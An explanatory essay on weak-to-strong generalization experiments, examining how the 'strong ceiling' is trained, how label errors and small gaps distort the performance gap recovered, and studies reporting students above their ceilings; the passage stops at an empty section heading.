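# Strong models trained on true labels as the ceiling in weak-to-strong generalization

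## The experiment and what each part stands for

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns from a weaker model's flawed answers and becomes more accurate than its teacher. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, study it because they expect people to face a similar problem later, when they have to train and check systems more capable than themselves. Most experiments compare the student with a "strong ceiling", which is the same model trained on correct answers instead. Researchers usually measure success as the share of the performance gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes.

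In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge this way. In finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of some task, each labelled with the wanted answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers finetune a reward model to predict which of two responses a human rater would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant that people use. The whole method depends on the raters' judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call it very effective as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

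Their example of behavior that raters cannot judge reliably is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably determine whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. Some of the reviewer's ratings would be wrong, and the model would train on them along with the correct ones. The example was speculative in 2023 but is less so now. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same million-line case after noting that models already generate vast amounts of code.

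Human supervision of superhuman systems is hard to study directly, partly because no such systems existed when the experiment was done. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the paper, states that nobody could study the problem directly at the time. Even with a broadly superhuman system, somebody would have to grade its behaviour to find out whether poor supervision had produced good behaviour, and nobody could. Before 2023, alignment researchers had mostly either worked on the problem in theory and in toy settings or run experiments in which people supervised models they could still evaluate, which left out the difficulty of supervising models that people can't evaluate.

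### Three steps and a ratio

Burns and colleagues, then a team at OpenAI, used a small model to stand in for the human and a large model to stand in for the superhuman system. They chose tasks to which people already have the answers. These answers are the true labels, also called "ground truth". They are whatever the dataset treats as correct, even if that is somebody's judgement. One of the datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions with several candidate answers. The team paired each question with one candidate at a time, and the model had to say whether that candidate was right.

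The experiment then takes three steps.

1. **Make the weak supervisor.** The researchers split the training data in half, keeping items that share a question in the same half, and finetune a small pretrained model on the first half with true labels. That model then predicts answers for the other half. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. The split matters because a model tends to do better on examples whose answers it has already seen, and labels from those examples would make the supervisor look stronger than it is.
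2. **Train the strong student.** They finetune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. It gets no true labels during this training.
3. **Train the strong ceiling.** They take the same larger pretrained model again, without the weak labels, and finetune it on true labels. Its test score is meant to show what the large model can do when it brings its full capabilities to the task.

The student could beat its supervisor because a large model may already have learned how to do the task in pretraining. It is trained to match the weak labels, and if it matched them perfectly, it would repeat every mistake and get the same score as the supervisor. But Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code follows the instructions. If so, the student doesn't have to learn anything new from the weak labels. It only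 needs them to identify which of its existing abilities to use, and rough labels might be enough for that. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has.

To put a number on the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each term is a score on the same test set. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 15 of them, so the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it matched the ceiling.

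The PGR can fall outside those two marks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports tests on photographs degraded in 19 different ways, and in 11 of them the student did worse than its weak supervisor, which makes the PGR negative. A student can also pass the ceiling, because the ceiling is one particular model's score. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a method for training reward models whose students finished, on average, 0.11 points above the ceiling when the test data came from the same source as the training data.

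### The analogy, part by part

The weak supervisor stands for the human, and its labels stand for the ratings people would give to work they can only partly follow. Those ratings would often be right, but they would be wrong more often as the work got harder. The strong student stands for the superhuman system after people have trained it on those ratings. The gap in ability between the two models stands for the gap between people and the system, and researchers can widen or narrow it by choosing models of different sizes. This flexibility is a large part of the setup's appeal. Any pair of models will work, and experiments produce results quickly because they need no human raters.

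The true labels stand for the facts of the matter, such as whether a million lines of code really contain a backdoor. In the target case, where people supervise a system that outperforms them, such facts exist but nobody has a list of them, so nobody can train a ceiling model. Nobody can compute the PGR either, because all three of its terms are test scores, and every test score needs an answer key. A company with a superhuman model and a staff of human raters could carry out the second step of the experiment, training the model on the raters' labels, but it could not measure how good the resulting student was or how often the raters had been right.

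Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that true labels will be missing for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and say they use such labels only for scientific and evaluation purposes. The machine-learning conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), keeps the footnote and states that true labels "would not be available in our target setting".

Burns and colleagues scored their methods against the true labels many times during development, so these labels helped determine which methods they kept. As a partial safeguard, they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language datasets until they had settled on their methods. They did not allow a method itself to use the true labels. On the language tasks, they tried tracking the student's accuracy on true labels during training and stopping when it was highest. This added about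 10 percentage points of PGR over stopping by the weak labels, but they ruled it out as cheating. That rule seems right if the aim is a method that people could one day use without true labels, although the choice between methods still depended on them.

The reward-modelling task is also odd because its true labels are human preferences between pairs of ChatGPT responses, even though human ratings are the flawed supervision in the target case. The calculation still works, because the small model predicts those preferences poorly and the ceiling model predicts them better. But a perfect score would only mean agreeing with the labellers, and a superhuman system would have to go beyond that.

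The experiment could show that a given training method brings out most of what a strong model can do, even with labels this bad. That conclusion could carry over to the target case, but the score could not.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used a series of models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The compute used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. The experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They began with plain finetuning on weak labels. In virtually every setting the student outperformed its supervisor, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

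On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. The share rose with both supervisor size and student size, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Even the pairs furthest apart recovered more than 20%. These figures are medians across datasets, and individual datasets varied a good deal.

In the chess task, the models saw the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next one. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of their gap, the reverse of the pattern on language. This is a concern because the target case is a large gap.

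On reward modelling, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close. Of the three tasks, this one most resembles what developers do when they align an assistant, so the weakest result came on the task where the analogy matters most in practice.

Burns and colleagues then tried to raise these numbers, and each remedy helped mainly in one place.

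- For the language tasks they added a term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR went from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students.
- For chess they used bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels data for a larger one still. This helped the biggest students most. In preliminary runs it did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.
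- For reward modelling they first gave the student extra next-word training on the conversations, with the human preferences left out. The PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training.

The 2023 paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. In the corresponding passage of the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues wrote "may". The milder word fits the evidence better because the results differ so much across the three tasks.

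These figures all come from 2023 models and are now dated, but researchers still use the experiment's design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and formula as a pipeline that later work has adopted, and in 2026 Anthropic gave a team of automated AI researchers the task of raising PGR.

Burns and colleagues named two ways the analogy fails, apart from the missing labels. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones (imitation saliency). The pretraining data of today's models also contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, whereas a superhuman system may never have seen superhuman answers (pretraining leakage). Either difference would make the measured PGRs too optimistic, by an amount that can't be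 determined from the PGRs themselves.

A PGR measured today is evidence about people supervising systems more capable than themselves only if several conditions hold. The ceiling must be close to what the strong model can really do, since a misplaced ceiling changes the student's score even when the student stays the same. The small model's mistakes must be similar to those people make, and the student's success must not depend too much on having seen the task before. It also matters whether the student used what it already knew or learned the task from the weak labels, because the case for optimism depends on the student using existing knowledge. Finally, a method that researchers chose because it scored well against an answer key must keep working where there is no key and nobody would notice if it failed.

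## How the ceiling is made and what it measures

The strong ceiling is a test score that depends on how researchers train and test the large model. Burns and colleagues used a different procedure for each of their three kinds of task.

### The training recipe

For the language tasks, the team turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions and dropped surplus items so that the two answers were about equally common. They balanced the test sets too, so guessing gets 50% accuracy. A pretrained language model ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The team replaced that layer with a classification head, a much smaller layer with two outputs, and initialized it with the old layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Chess models kept their ordinary output and wrote out a move. Reward models got a head with a single output, which scores one response at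 a time. The predicted preference between two responses depends on the difference in their scores.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Yes or no | The next move | A score for each response |
| Passes over the training data (epochs) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | By weak labels, for the student | None | None |
| True label | The dataset's answer | The puzzle's best first move | The response a labeller preferred |

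Early stopping means ending training where the model does best on a held-out validation set. The student's validation set has weak labels. Burns and colleagues give no separate stopping rule for the ceiling.

The ceiling model trains on only half of the training data. A walkthrough on Tencent Cloud's developer site, which quotes OpenAI's released code, shows that this is the same half that the supervisor labels for the student. The student and the ceiling model therefore train on the same examples with different labels, which makes for a suitable comparison.

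In a later version of the code, Burns and colleagues appear to train the ceiling on different examples from the student. To save training runs, they train one model of each size on true labels and use it as both a supervisor and a ceiling, and a supervisor has to train on a different half of the data from the one it labels for the student. They warn that the released code does not use exactly the paper's settings, so this may not affect the published numbers.

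Even when the student and the ceiling model train on the same examples, their labels differ in format as well as accuracy. On the language tasks, the weak labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes", while the true labels are a plain yes or no. The student therefore gets information about its supervisor's confidence that has no equivalent in the ceiling model's labels.

The ceiling also depends on the training settings. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of tuning and chose their settings using only smaller models and eight of the datasets, so they did not search for the settings that would give GPT-4 its best score on true labels.

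### What the score could mean

Burns and colleagues write that the ceiling should "intuitively" correspond to "everything the strong model knows". On this reading, the ceiling is the best performance the model could reach under any training.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with open models, instead takes a PGR of 1 to mean that the student does as well as it would have with perfect supervision. On this reading, PGR compares two kinds of labels under the same training budget, and some other training might have got more out of the student.

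On the most modest reading, the ceiling is the score this model reaches with this training recipe and this many labels, which is exactly what the experiment measures. The experiment also gives reasonably good support for reading the ceiling as the model's score under perfect supervision, provided that the true labels are correct and the two training runs differ only in their labels. This reading probably matters most in practice, because a developer with unreliable raters wants to know how much the raters' mistakes lower the model's performance. The experiment does not support reading the ceiling as a measure of everything the model knows.

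The ceiling may differ from what the strong model had learned before it was trained on true labels. It would be too low if the training recipe didn't bring out all of that knowledge, and too high if the model learned something new from the true labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that shows how a model could learn from the labels themselves. The paper's method finetunes a model on labels it generates itself, after searching for a set that is consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The method was tested on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. A model trained on true labels could learn the rule from the examples, and its score would then reflect what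 it had learned from the labels.

On two ordinary tasks, spotting common misconceptions and checking solutions to school maths problems, the same method matched training on true labels. On these tasks, the ceiling probably reflects knowledge the model already had, though it may not reflect all of it.

A student may come close to its ceiling, and a handful of other methods may fail to improve it, while both the student and the ceiling model remain well below what the strong model could do with better training. After several attempts to improve its students had failed, EleutherAI suggested that plain weak-to-strong training might already be close to eliciting everything the strong model "knows", but its experiments can't show that.

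*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence that a model trained on true labels misses questions that the same model can answer after different training. The paper tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks from 2023. On average the large models scored 75.1% before weak-to-strong training, 82.5% as students and 86.3% as ceilings. The student correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the weak supervisor got right.

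Goel and colleagues conclude that this can only be knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That seems too strong, because two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical mistakes, so a second ceiling model would also get some of these questions right. Either explanation is a reason not to treat one ceiling run as a complete record of what the model can do.

They also propose a higher ceiling of 89.2%, which counts a question as answered correctly if either the ceiling model or the supervisor gets it right. This is much weaker evidence than the 86.3% ceiling, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. The combined score therefore rises even if the second model guesses at random. Combining the 86.3% ceiling model with coin flips would give about 93%.

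### One model with several ceilings

Burns and colleagues compare linear probing with full finetuning, which shows how much the training recipe can change the score. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. It can only use information that the activations already contain in a simple enough form. Full finetuning can also change the model's internals.

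On a subset of the language tasks, strong models trained on true labels averaged 72% with a linear probe and 82% with full finetuning. A student at 77% would be above the linear-probe ceiling but below the finetuning ceiling.

The team also finetuned the model on weak labels, froze it, and then trained a probe on true labels. The probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between the other two scores, and it clearly beat the ordinary student. The main body of the model had trained only on weak labels, yet its activations now held the true answers in a form that a simple classifier could read. The student's own answers therefore understate the information inside it, and the first probe's 72% understated what the model could do.

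The choice of training examples matters even when every label is correct. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues ranked examples by the smallest model that could reliably get them right. They then trained models on true labels without the harder examples, keeping the number of examples and the test set the same. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples back in, but for the smaller models it began to fall once the examples became too difficult to fit. Leaving out some of the hardest examples would therefore have raised the ceiling for those models, even though the labels were correct.

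A few of the datasets also show inverse scaling with true labels: larger models score worse than smaller ones after the same training. It is more likely that the training recipe works poorly for the larger models, or that the dataset measures something other than the skill it is supposed to test, than that the larger models know less.

EleutherAI's replication also changed how the ceiling was trained and scored. It finetuned models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and made three passes over the data. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, instead of by accuracy. EleutherAI's PGRs and the original paper's therefore refer to different ceilings, even on the same datasets. On four datasets, all three of EleutherAI's models, including a supervisor with only half a billion parameters, scored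 above 0.999, which left almost no gap to measure.

Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra next-word training, which raised the ceiling as well as the student. In principle, this training revealed none of the true labels, because it used every response, including those that raters ranked worst. However, some of the responses may have come from humans or stronger models, so the model could still have learned from better examples than a weak supervisor could provide.

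This step also improved the models trained on true preference labels, so their earlier scores were not the best they could do with those labels. If the team had kept the old ceiling, some of the student's gain would have come from better general preparation but looked like better use of weak labels. The team avoided this by using a ceiling that had gone through the same step, and the PGR still rose.

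The weak supervisor in that comparison had not received the extra training. The team ran a second version in which it had, and the PGR improved there too. This makes the result more convincing, because the improvement does not depend on giving the extra training only to the large model.

### Whose answers count as true

A ceiling also depends on where its true labels come from. In chess, the labels are the best moves in puzzles, which depend little on people's opinions. Four of the 22 language datasets come from a collection called ETHICS, for which people had to decide the answers to questions such as whether an excuse is valid or whether a statement is just. Maths labels can involve judgement too. To produce true labels for their maths task, Wen and colleagues used another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check the intermediate steps of each solution.

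In reward modelling, the true labels are human preferences, so the ceiling is the strong model trained on human ratings. In the target case, that same model is the student. A PGR of 1 would mean that a small model's labels had produced a reward model as good as one trained on ordinary human ratings.

That would be useful because developers could collect fewer ratings. But a student that reached this ceiling would only match the method the researchers hope to improve on.

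Training on individual ratings can be a poor way to predict a group's preferences. Wen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a dataset in which people compare two assistant responses. Each training example had one annotator's label, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. A model trained on its own generated labels did substantially better on the test than the same model trained on the human labels. If one person's choice is this unreliable, a ceiling built from individual preferences may be too low. The OpenAI labels came from a different process, so the size of the effect could be quite different there.

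Some tasks have true labels that don't depend on annotators' opinions. Wen and colleagues also gave models pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written, with true labels taken from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. Five annotators averaged 60% on a sample of the test questions, while training on true labels gave about 80%, as did the method that used no labels. Guessing an author's gender is of little use for alignment, but this ceiling is closer to the kind needed for the target case because it measures how far the model exceeds its human judges.

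### Errors in the answer key

A dataset may record the wrong answer even when a question has a definite one. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in four datasets. One of them, PAWS, tests whether a model can tell if two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, and is among the 22 language datasets in the 2023 experiments.

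Researchers had several language models relabel a random sample of 160 PAWS items. Wherever the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either answer. They found that 6.2% of the sample was mislabeled, and they estimate that at least 3.0% of the full dataset is. The true rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked items where the models agreed with the original label. The other three datasets they checked had error rates between 8% and 21%.

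An error in the test labels lowers the score of a model that gives the right answer. If a fraction *e* of yes-or-no test labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes, a model with real accuracy *a* gets a measured score of

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Measured accuracy counts correct answers to correctly labelled questions, plus wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. If 6.2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 93.8%. A supervisor, student and ceiling model with real accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% would score about 58.8%, 71.9% and 85.0%.

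The PGR stays at 0.5 in this example. Random errors in the test labels pull every score towards 50% by the same proportion, so the gap shrinks but the student still closes the same share of it. The errors also make the PGR noisier, because the same amount of chance variation is larger relative to the smaller gap. In Goel and colleagues' runs, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling averaged only about 7 points to begin with.

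Systematic labeling errors are a bigger problem than random ones because a model can learn them. The ceiling model usually trains on labels from the same source as the test labels. If annotators repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, the model can learn it in training and then be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

Nahum and colleagues found signs of this when they corrected the test labels and rescored nine models, with the four datasets pooled. GPT-4, which they had only prompted, rose from 73% to 83% accuracy. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model finetuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and its ROC AUC rank dropped from second to eighth. A second finetuned model stayed at 87%.

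Part of GPT-4's gain came from the method, because the researchers reconsidered only labels that a group of language models, including GPT-4, had disputed. DeBERTa-v3's fall is harder to dismiss, and it means the finetuned model had matched the wrong label more often than the right one on the corrected items.

A strong ceiling is also a finetuned model, so errors of this kind could inflate its score. The student would learn the same errors only indirectly, from a supervisor trained on the dataset's labels, and might repeat fewer of them. It would then score lower than the ceiling on examples where its answer was correct and the label was wrong. But errors in the training labels can also make the ceiling model worse at the task. When Nahum and colleagues flipped or removed training labels that conflicted with language models' confident predictions, their finetuned models improved by up to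 4%. These two effects change the ceiling's score in opposite directions, and the error rate alone does not determine which is larger.

Some bad labels reflect errors in reasoning rather than slips. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists benchmark items whose labels are wrong, misleading or unsupported by the text. In one item, the premise is that countries with capital punishment have less crime, the question is whether it follows that capital punishment deters crime, and the label is "yes". A model that can tell correlation from causation would lose a point on this item, and a more capable model may be more likely to lose it.

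In a side experiment with images rather than text, Burns and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The larger student's ceiling was 74.9%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that close to 20% of the labels in that validation set are wrong. Some of the 25 points between the ceiling and a perfect score are therefore probably due to wrong labels rather than to the model.

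## When the ceiling is set too low or too high

The ceiling is the score of one model after one training run, so it can easily be a few points away from what the strong model could really do. How much this matters depends on how far the supervisor scores below the ceiling.

### How an error in the ceiling changes the PGR

Call the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling *w*, *s* and *c*. The PGR is (s − w) / (c − w), and the ceiling appears only in the denominator. The derivative with respect to the ceiling is

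dPGR/dc = −(s − w) / (c − w)² = −PGR / (c − w)

If the student beats its supervisor, a higher ceiling lowers the PGR even though the student hasn't changed. The same error in the ceiling matters more when the gap between ceiling and supervisor is small, because that gap, c − w, is the denominator of the PGR. Moving the ceiling by one point changes the PGR by about a thirtieth of its value when the gap is 30 points, and by about a quarter when it is 4 points.

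| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 80 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 75 | 90 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 75 | 100 | 40 | 0.375 |
| 70 | 73 | 73 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 73 | 74 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 73 | 75 | 5 | 0.60 |

If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, the ceiling has to drop ten points, from 90% to 80%, to raise the PGR from 0.5 to 0.75. If the supervisor scores 70% and the student 73%, a one-point drop in the ceiling, from 74% to 73%, raises the PGR from 0.75 to 1. Chance alone can move the measured ceiling by a point, since the standard error of a 74% score on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points.

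Setting the ceiling too low changes the PGR more than setting it too high by the same amount. In the first example, a ceiling ten points too low raises the PGR by 0.25, while one ten points too high lowers it by only 0.125. So if researchers' ceilings were too low as often as too high, by similar amounts, their average PGR would still be too high.

Errors in the other scores also matter more when the gap is small. One extra point for the student adds 1/(c − w) to the PGR, which is about 0.03 for a 30-point gap and 0.25 for a 4-point gap.

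### When the gap nearly disappears

If the ceiling equals the supervisor's score, the PGR is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the ceiling is lower than the supervisor's score, the PGR changes sign. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 68%. A student at 73%, better than both, gets a PGR of −1.5, while a student at 66%, worse than both, gets a PGR of 2.

The weak supervisor also trains on true labels, so it can score higher than the strong student's ceiling. This can happen in practice on the few datasets where Burns and colleagues found inverse scaling, meaning that larger models scored lower than smaller ones.

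EleutherAI ran into a milder version of the problem in its replication, which used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from the 2023 experiments. All its models scored above 0.999 on three of the ETHICS datasets and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling on these four datasets was less than 0.001, so a difference in the fourth decimal place can change the PGR completely. EleutherAI sensibly left them out of its other results, which therefore only describe tasks that the supervisor could not already do almost perfectly.

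The PGR was positive on all of the other 21 datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect is real, because EleutherAI's models, training method and measure of performance all differed from OpenAI's. The size of the effect varied a lot between datasets, and in one set of side experiments some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI cut them off its graph.

The same variation makes it hard to tell whether a new method helps. EleutherAI found that the auxiliary confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135 and a rank-based test gave p = 0.079. Neither is strong evidence of a typical improvement. Both tests account for the size of each difference, so a few large losses can cancel out many small gains. When researchers compare PGRs, a tiny change in the student's score can produce a large loss on a dataset with a small gap.

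Burns and colleagues summarize their language results with medians across the 22 datasets. A median is reasonable because one extreme PGR hardly affects it but could distort an average. However, a median can hide failures. Five datasets with PGRs of −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a median of 0.5, and five datasets with PGRs between 0.45 and 0.55 could have the same median. In the first group, one student did worse than its supervisor, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on the method.

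Researchers could instead divide the total points that students recovered across all the datasets by the total points available. Datasets with small gaps would then have little influence, but a few with large gaps might dominate the result.

### Students that score above the ceiling

In the 2026 reward-model study mentioned earlier, students performed slightly above their ceiling, which means a PGR above 1 (100%). Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that students exceeded it by more on maths problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*.

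The supervisor is an off-the-shelf chat model that answers each question ten times. The share of those answers that match the most common one measures its confidence. Training then has two stages.

1. The researchers keep the questions on which the supervisor is confident and finetune the strong model on its worked solutions.
2. The resulting student answers the questions they had discarded. They add its confident answers to the training set and finetune the original strong model again on the combined set.

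The second stage exists because filtering removes hard questions along with wrong answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder MATH dataset. In the table, the plain student was trained on all the supervisor's answers without filtering, and the best student is the most accurate one trained with the two-stage method.

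| Strong model and test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap | Plain student | Best student | Best PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 80.4 | 5.6 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 120.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 75.7 | 27.3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 126.8% |

The PGR exceeds 100% in the three cases where the gap is under ten points, but not in the case where it is 27 points. Yet the method improved accuracy most in the 27-point case, where the best student beat the plain one by about 10.5 points and the PGR rose by 39 percentage points. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, a smaller gain of 6.3 points raised the PGR by 113 percentage points.

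The best students also beat their ceilings by only 10 or 11 questions on the 500-question MATH test. Shi and colleagues rescored 13 versions of the DeepSeek student on 5,000 questions. Seven had passed the ceiling on the smaller test, but only three did on the larger one, and the student with a PGR of 126.8% dropped to 107.2%. They conclude that the smaller test is reliable enough. That seems fair for comparing accuracy, but not for deciding whether a student has passed its ceiling.

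The reported PGRs are the best from many threshold settings, and picking the highest test score favors lucky runs. This selection can't explain everything, because for Llama 3 on GSM8K, 10 of the 16 second-stage versions scored above the ceiling. However, all 16 were compared with the same ceiling score. If that score had been one point higher, which is roughly the standard error of a score on this test, only one of the ten would still have passed it. The results are fairly convincing evidence that the best students came close to the ceiling, but much weaker evidence that any student exceeded it.

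A student could still plausibly do better, because a label for a maths problem can be a whole worked solution, and two correct solutions may not be equally useful for training. When Shi and colleagues used only final answers instead of worked solutions, the ceiling on GSM8K fell from 80.4% to 30.9%, so the ceiling depends on more than whether the labels are correct. A chat model's solutions might be better training material than the dataset's own, even if some of the chat model's are wrong.

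The yes-or-no tasks fit this explanation, because their labels contain no working and no student passed the ceiling. Shi and colleagues' best PGRs with Qwen models were 66% on SciQ, 51% on PAWS and 46% on the justice part of ETHICS. The filtering method also differed, so the type of label may not be the only reason.

PAWS also shows that when the gap is small, a small change in accuracy can change the PGR a lot. The smaller of the two Qwen students had a gap of 2.75 points. One threshold setting lowered its accuracy by about half a point, which reduced its PGR from 38% to 18%. The gap is also smaller than the share of PAWS labels that are wrong, which the relabeling study discussed earlier put at 3% or more.

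In the theory that Shi and colleagues draw on, a student can outperform its supervisor by correcting wrong labels that conflict with the rest of its training data, and by extending what it has learned to examples on which the supervisor had low confidence. Neither mechanism explains how a student could outperform a model trained on true labels.

A student might beat the ceiling because weak labels can be less noisy than true labels. Suppose 70% of competent annotators would answer "yes" to a question. The dataset records a single "yes" or "no", while the supervisor might give a 65% chance of "yes", which is closer to the 70%. A model trained on the recorded answers would learn the right probabilities given enough examples, but with few it might fit chance differences in who labeled each example. The supervisor has also learned from true labels on its own half of the data, so its predictions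 can pass on information from examples that the ceiling model never trained on. Shi and colleagues' experiments don't test either explanation.

### What the supervisor may know that the ceiling model doesn't

A small model may also contain knowledge that a larger one lacks. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge, and they tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They paired each of four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students with 7 to 9 billion, for 12 pairs in total, and trained the students with the auxiliary confidence loss.

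Their similarity measure adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree by chance on 82% of yes-or-no questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agreed on 91%, they would be 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version uses the probabilities that models give to each answer instead of just their final choices.

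Strong students gained more accuracy from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But the supervisors were also more accurate than the students were before this training, at 79.2% against 75.1% on average, and a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is more accurate relative to it. After controlling for this difference, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Squaring the correlations shows that similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation left after accounting for the accuracy difference.

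The remaining correlation is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from 180 training runs. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so the experiment is closer to 15 independent observations. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker supervisors after some of those supervisors' students had lost accuracy. They measured gains from each student's own starting score, so a student could gain accuracy without beating its supervisor.

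The table groups the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered them correctly, and shows how often the student was right in each group. The purpose of this grouping was to find out where the students' accuracy came from.

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 72% to elicitation and the 42% to complementary knowledge. The 42% is an average over the 12 pairs, which range from 35% to 50%. The supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong on only about 3 questions in 100, so the student's correct answers on these questions add little more than one point to its accuracy. The ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong on about 10 questions in 100, where the student's correct answers add about seven points. The untrained student could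 probably have answered many of these questions already, so the table breaks down its final accuracy, not its gains.

Part of even that one point may not have come from the supervisor. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on a different random half of the true labels changed about 11% of its predictions. If the two versions are equally accurate, half of those changes, or about 5.5% of all questions, go from wrong to right. The ceiling model was wrong on 13.7% of questions, so retraining alone might correct around 40% of its mistakes. This is a rough estimate based on averages, but it shows that 42% is not surprising.

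However, the student was right only 12% of the time when both other models were wrong. The difference between 42% and 12% suggests that it learned something from the supervisor, although the questions the supervisor got right were probably also easier. The best test would be to train a second ceiling model and see how often it is right on the same 3% of questions. Without that comparison, complementary knowledge could contribute anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

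On its own training examples, the student was right 59% of the time when the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, and 56% of the time when the reverse was true. It had learned many of the supervisor's correct answers, but on new questions its answers were more like the ceiling model's.

On average across all runs, the student closed 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.46. With the combined ceiling of 89.2% discussed earlier, the gap is 10 points and the PGR is 0.33. The true maximum could be above or below that combined score, so neither PGR is the share of the model's full ability that the student reached.

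### The ceiling as a fixed reference point

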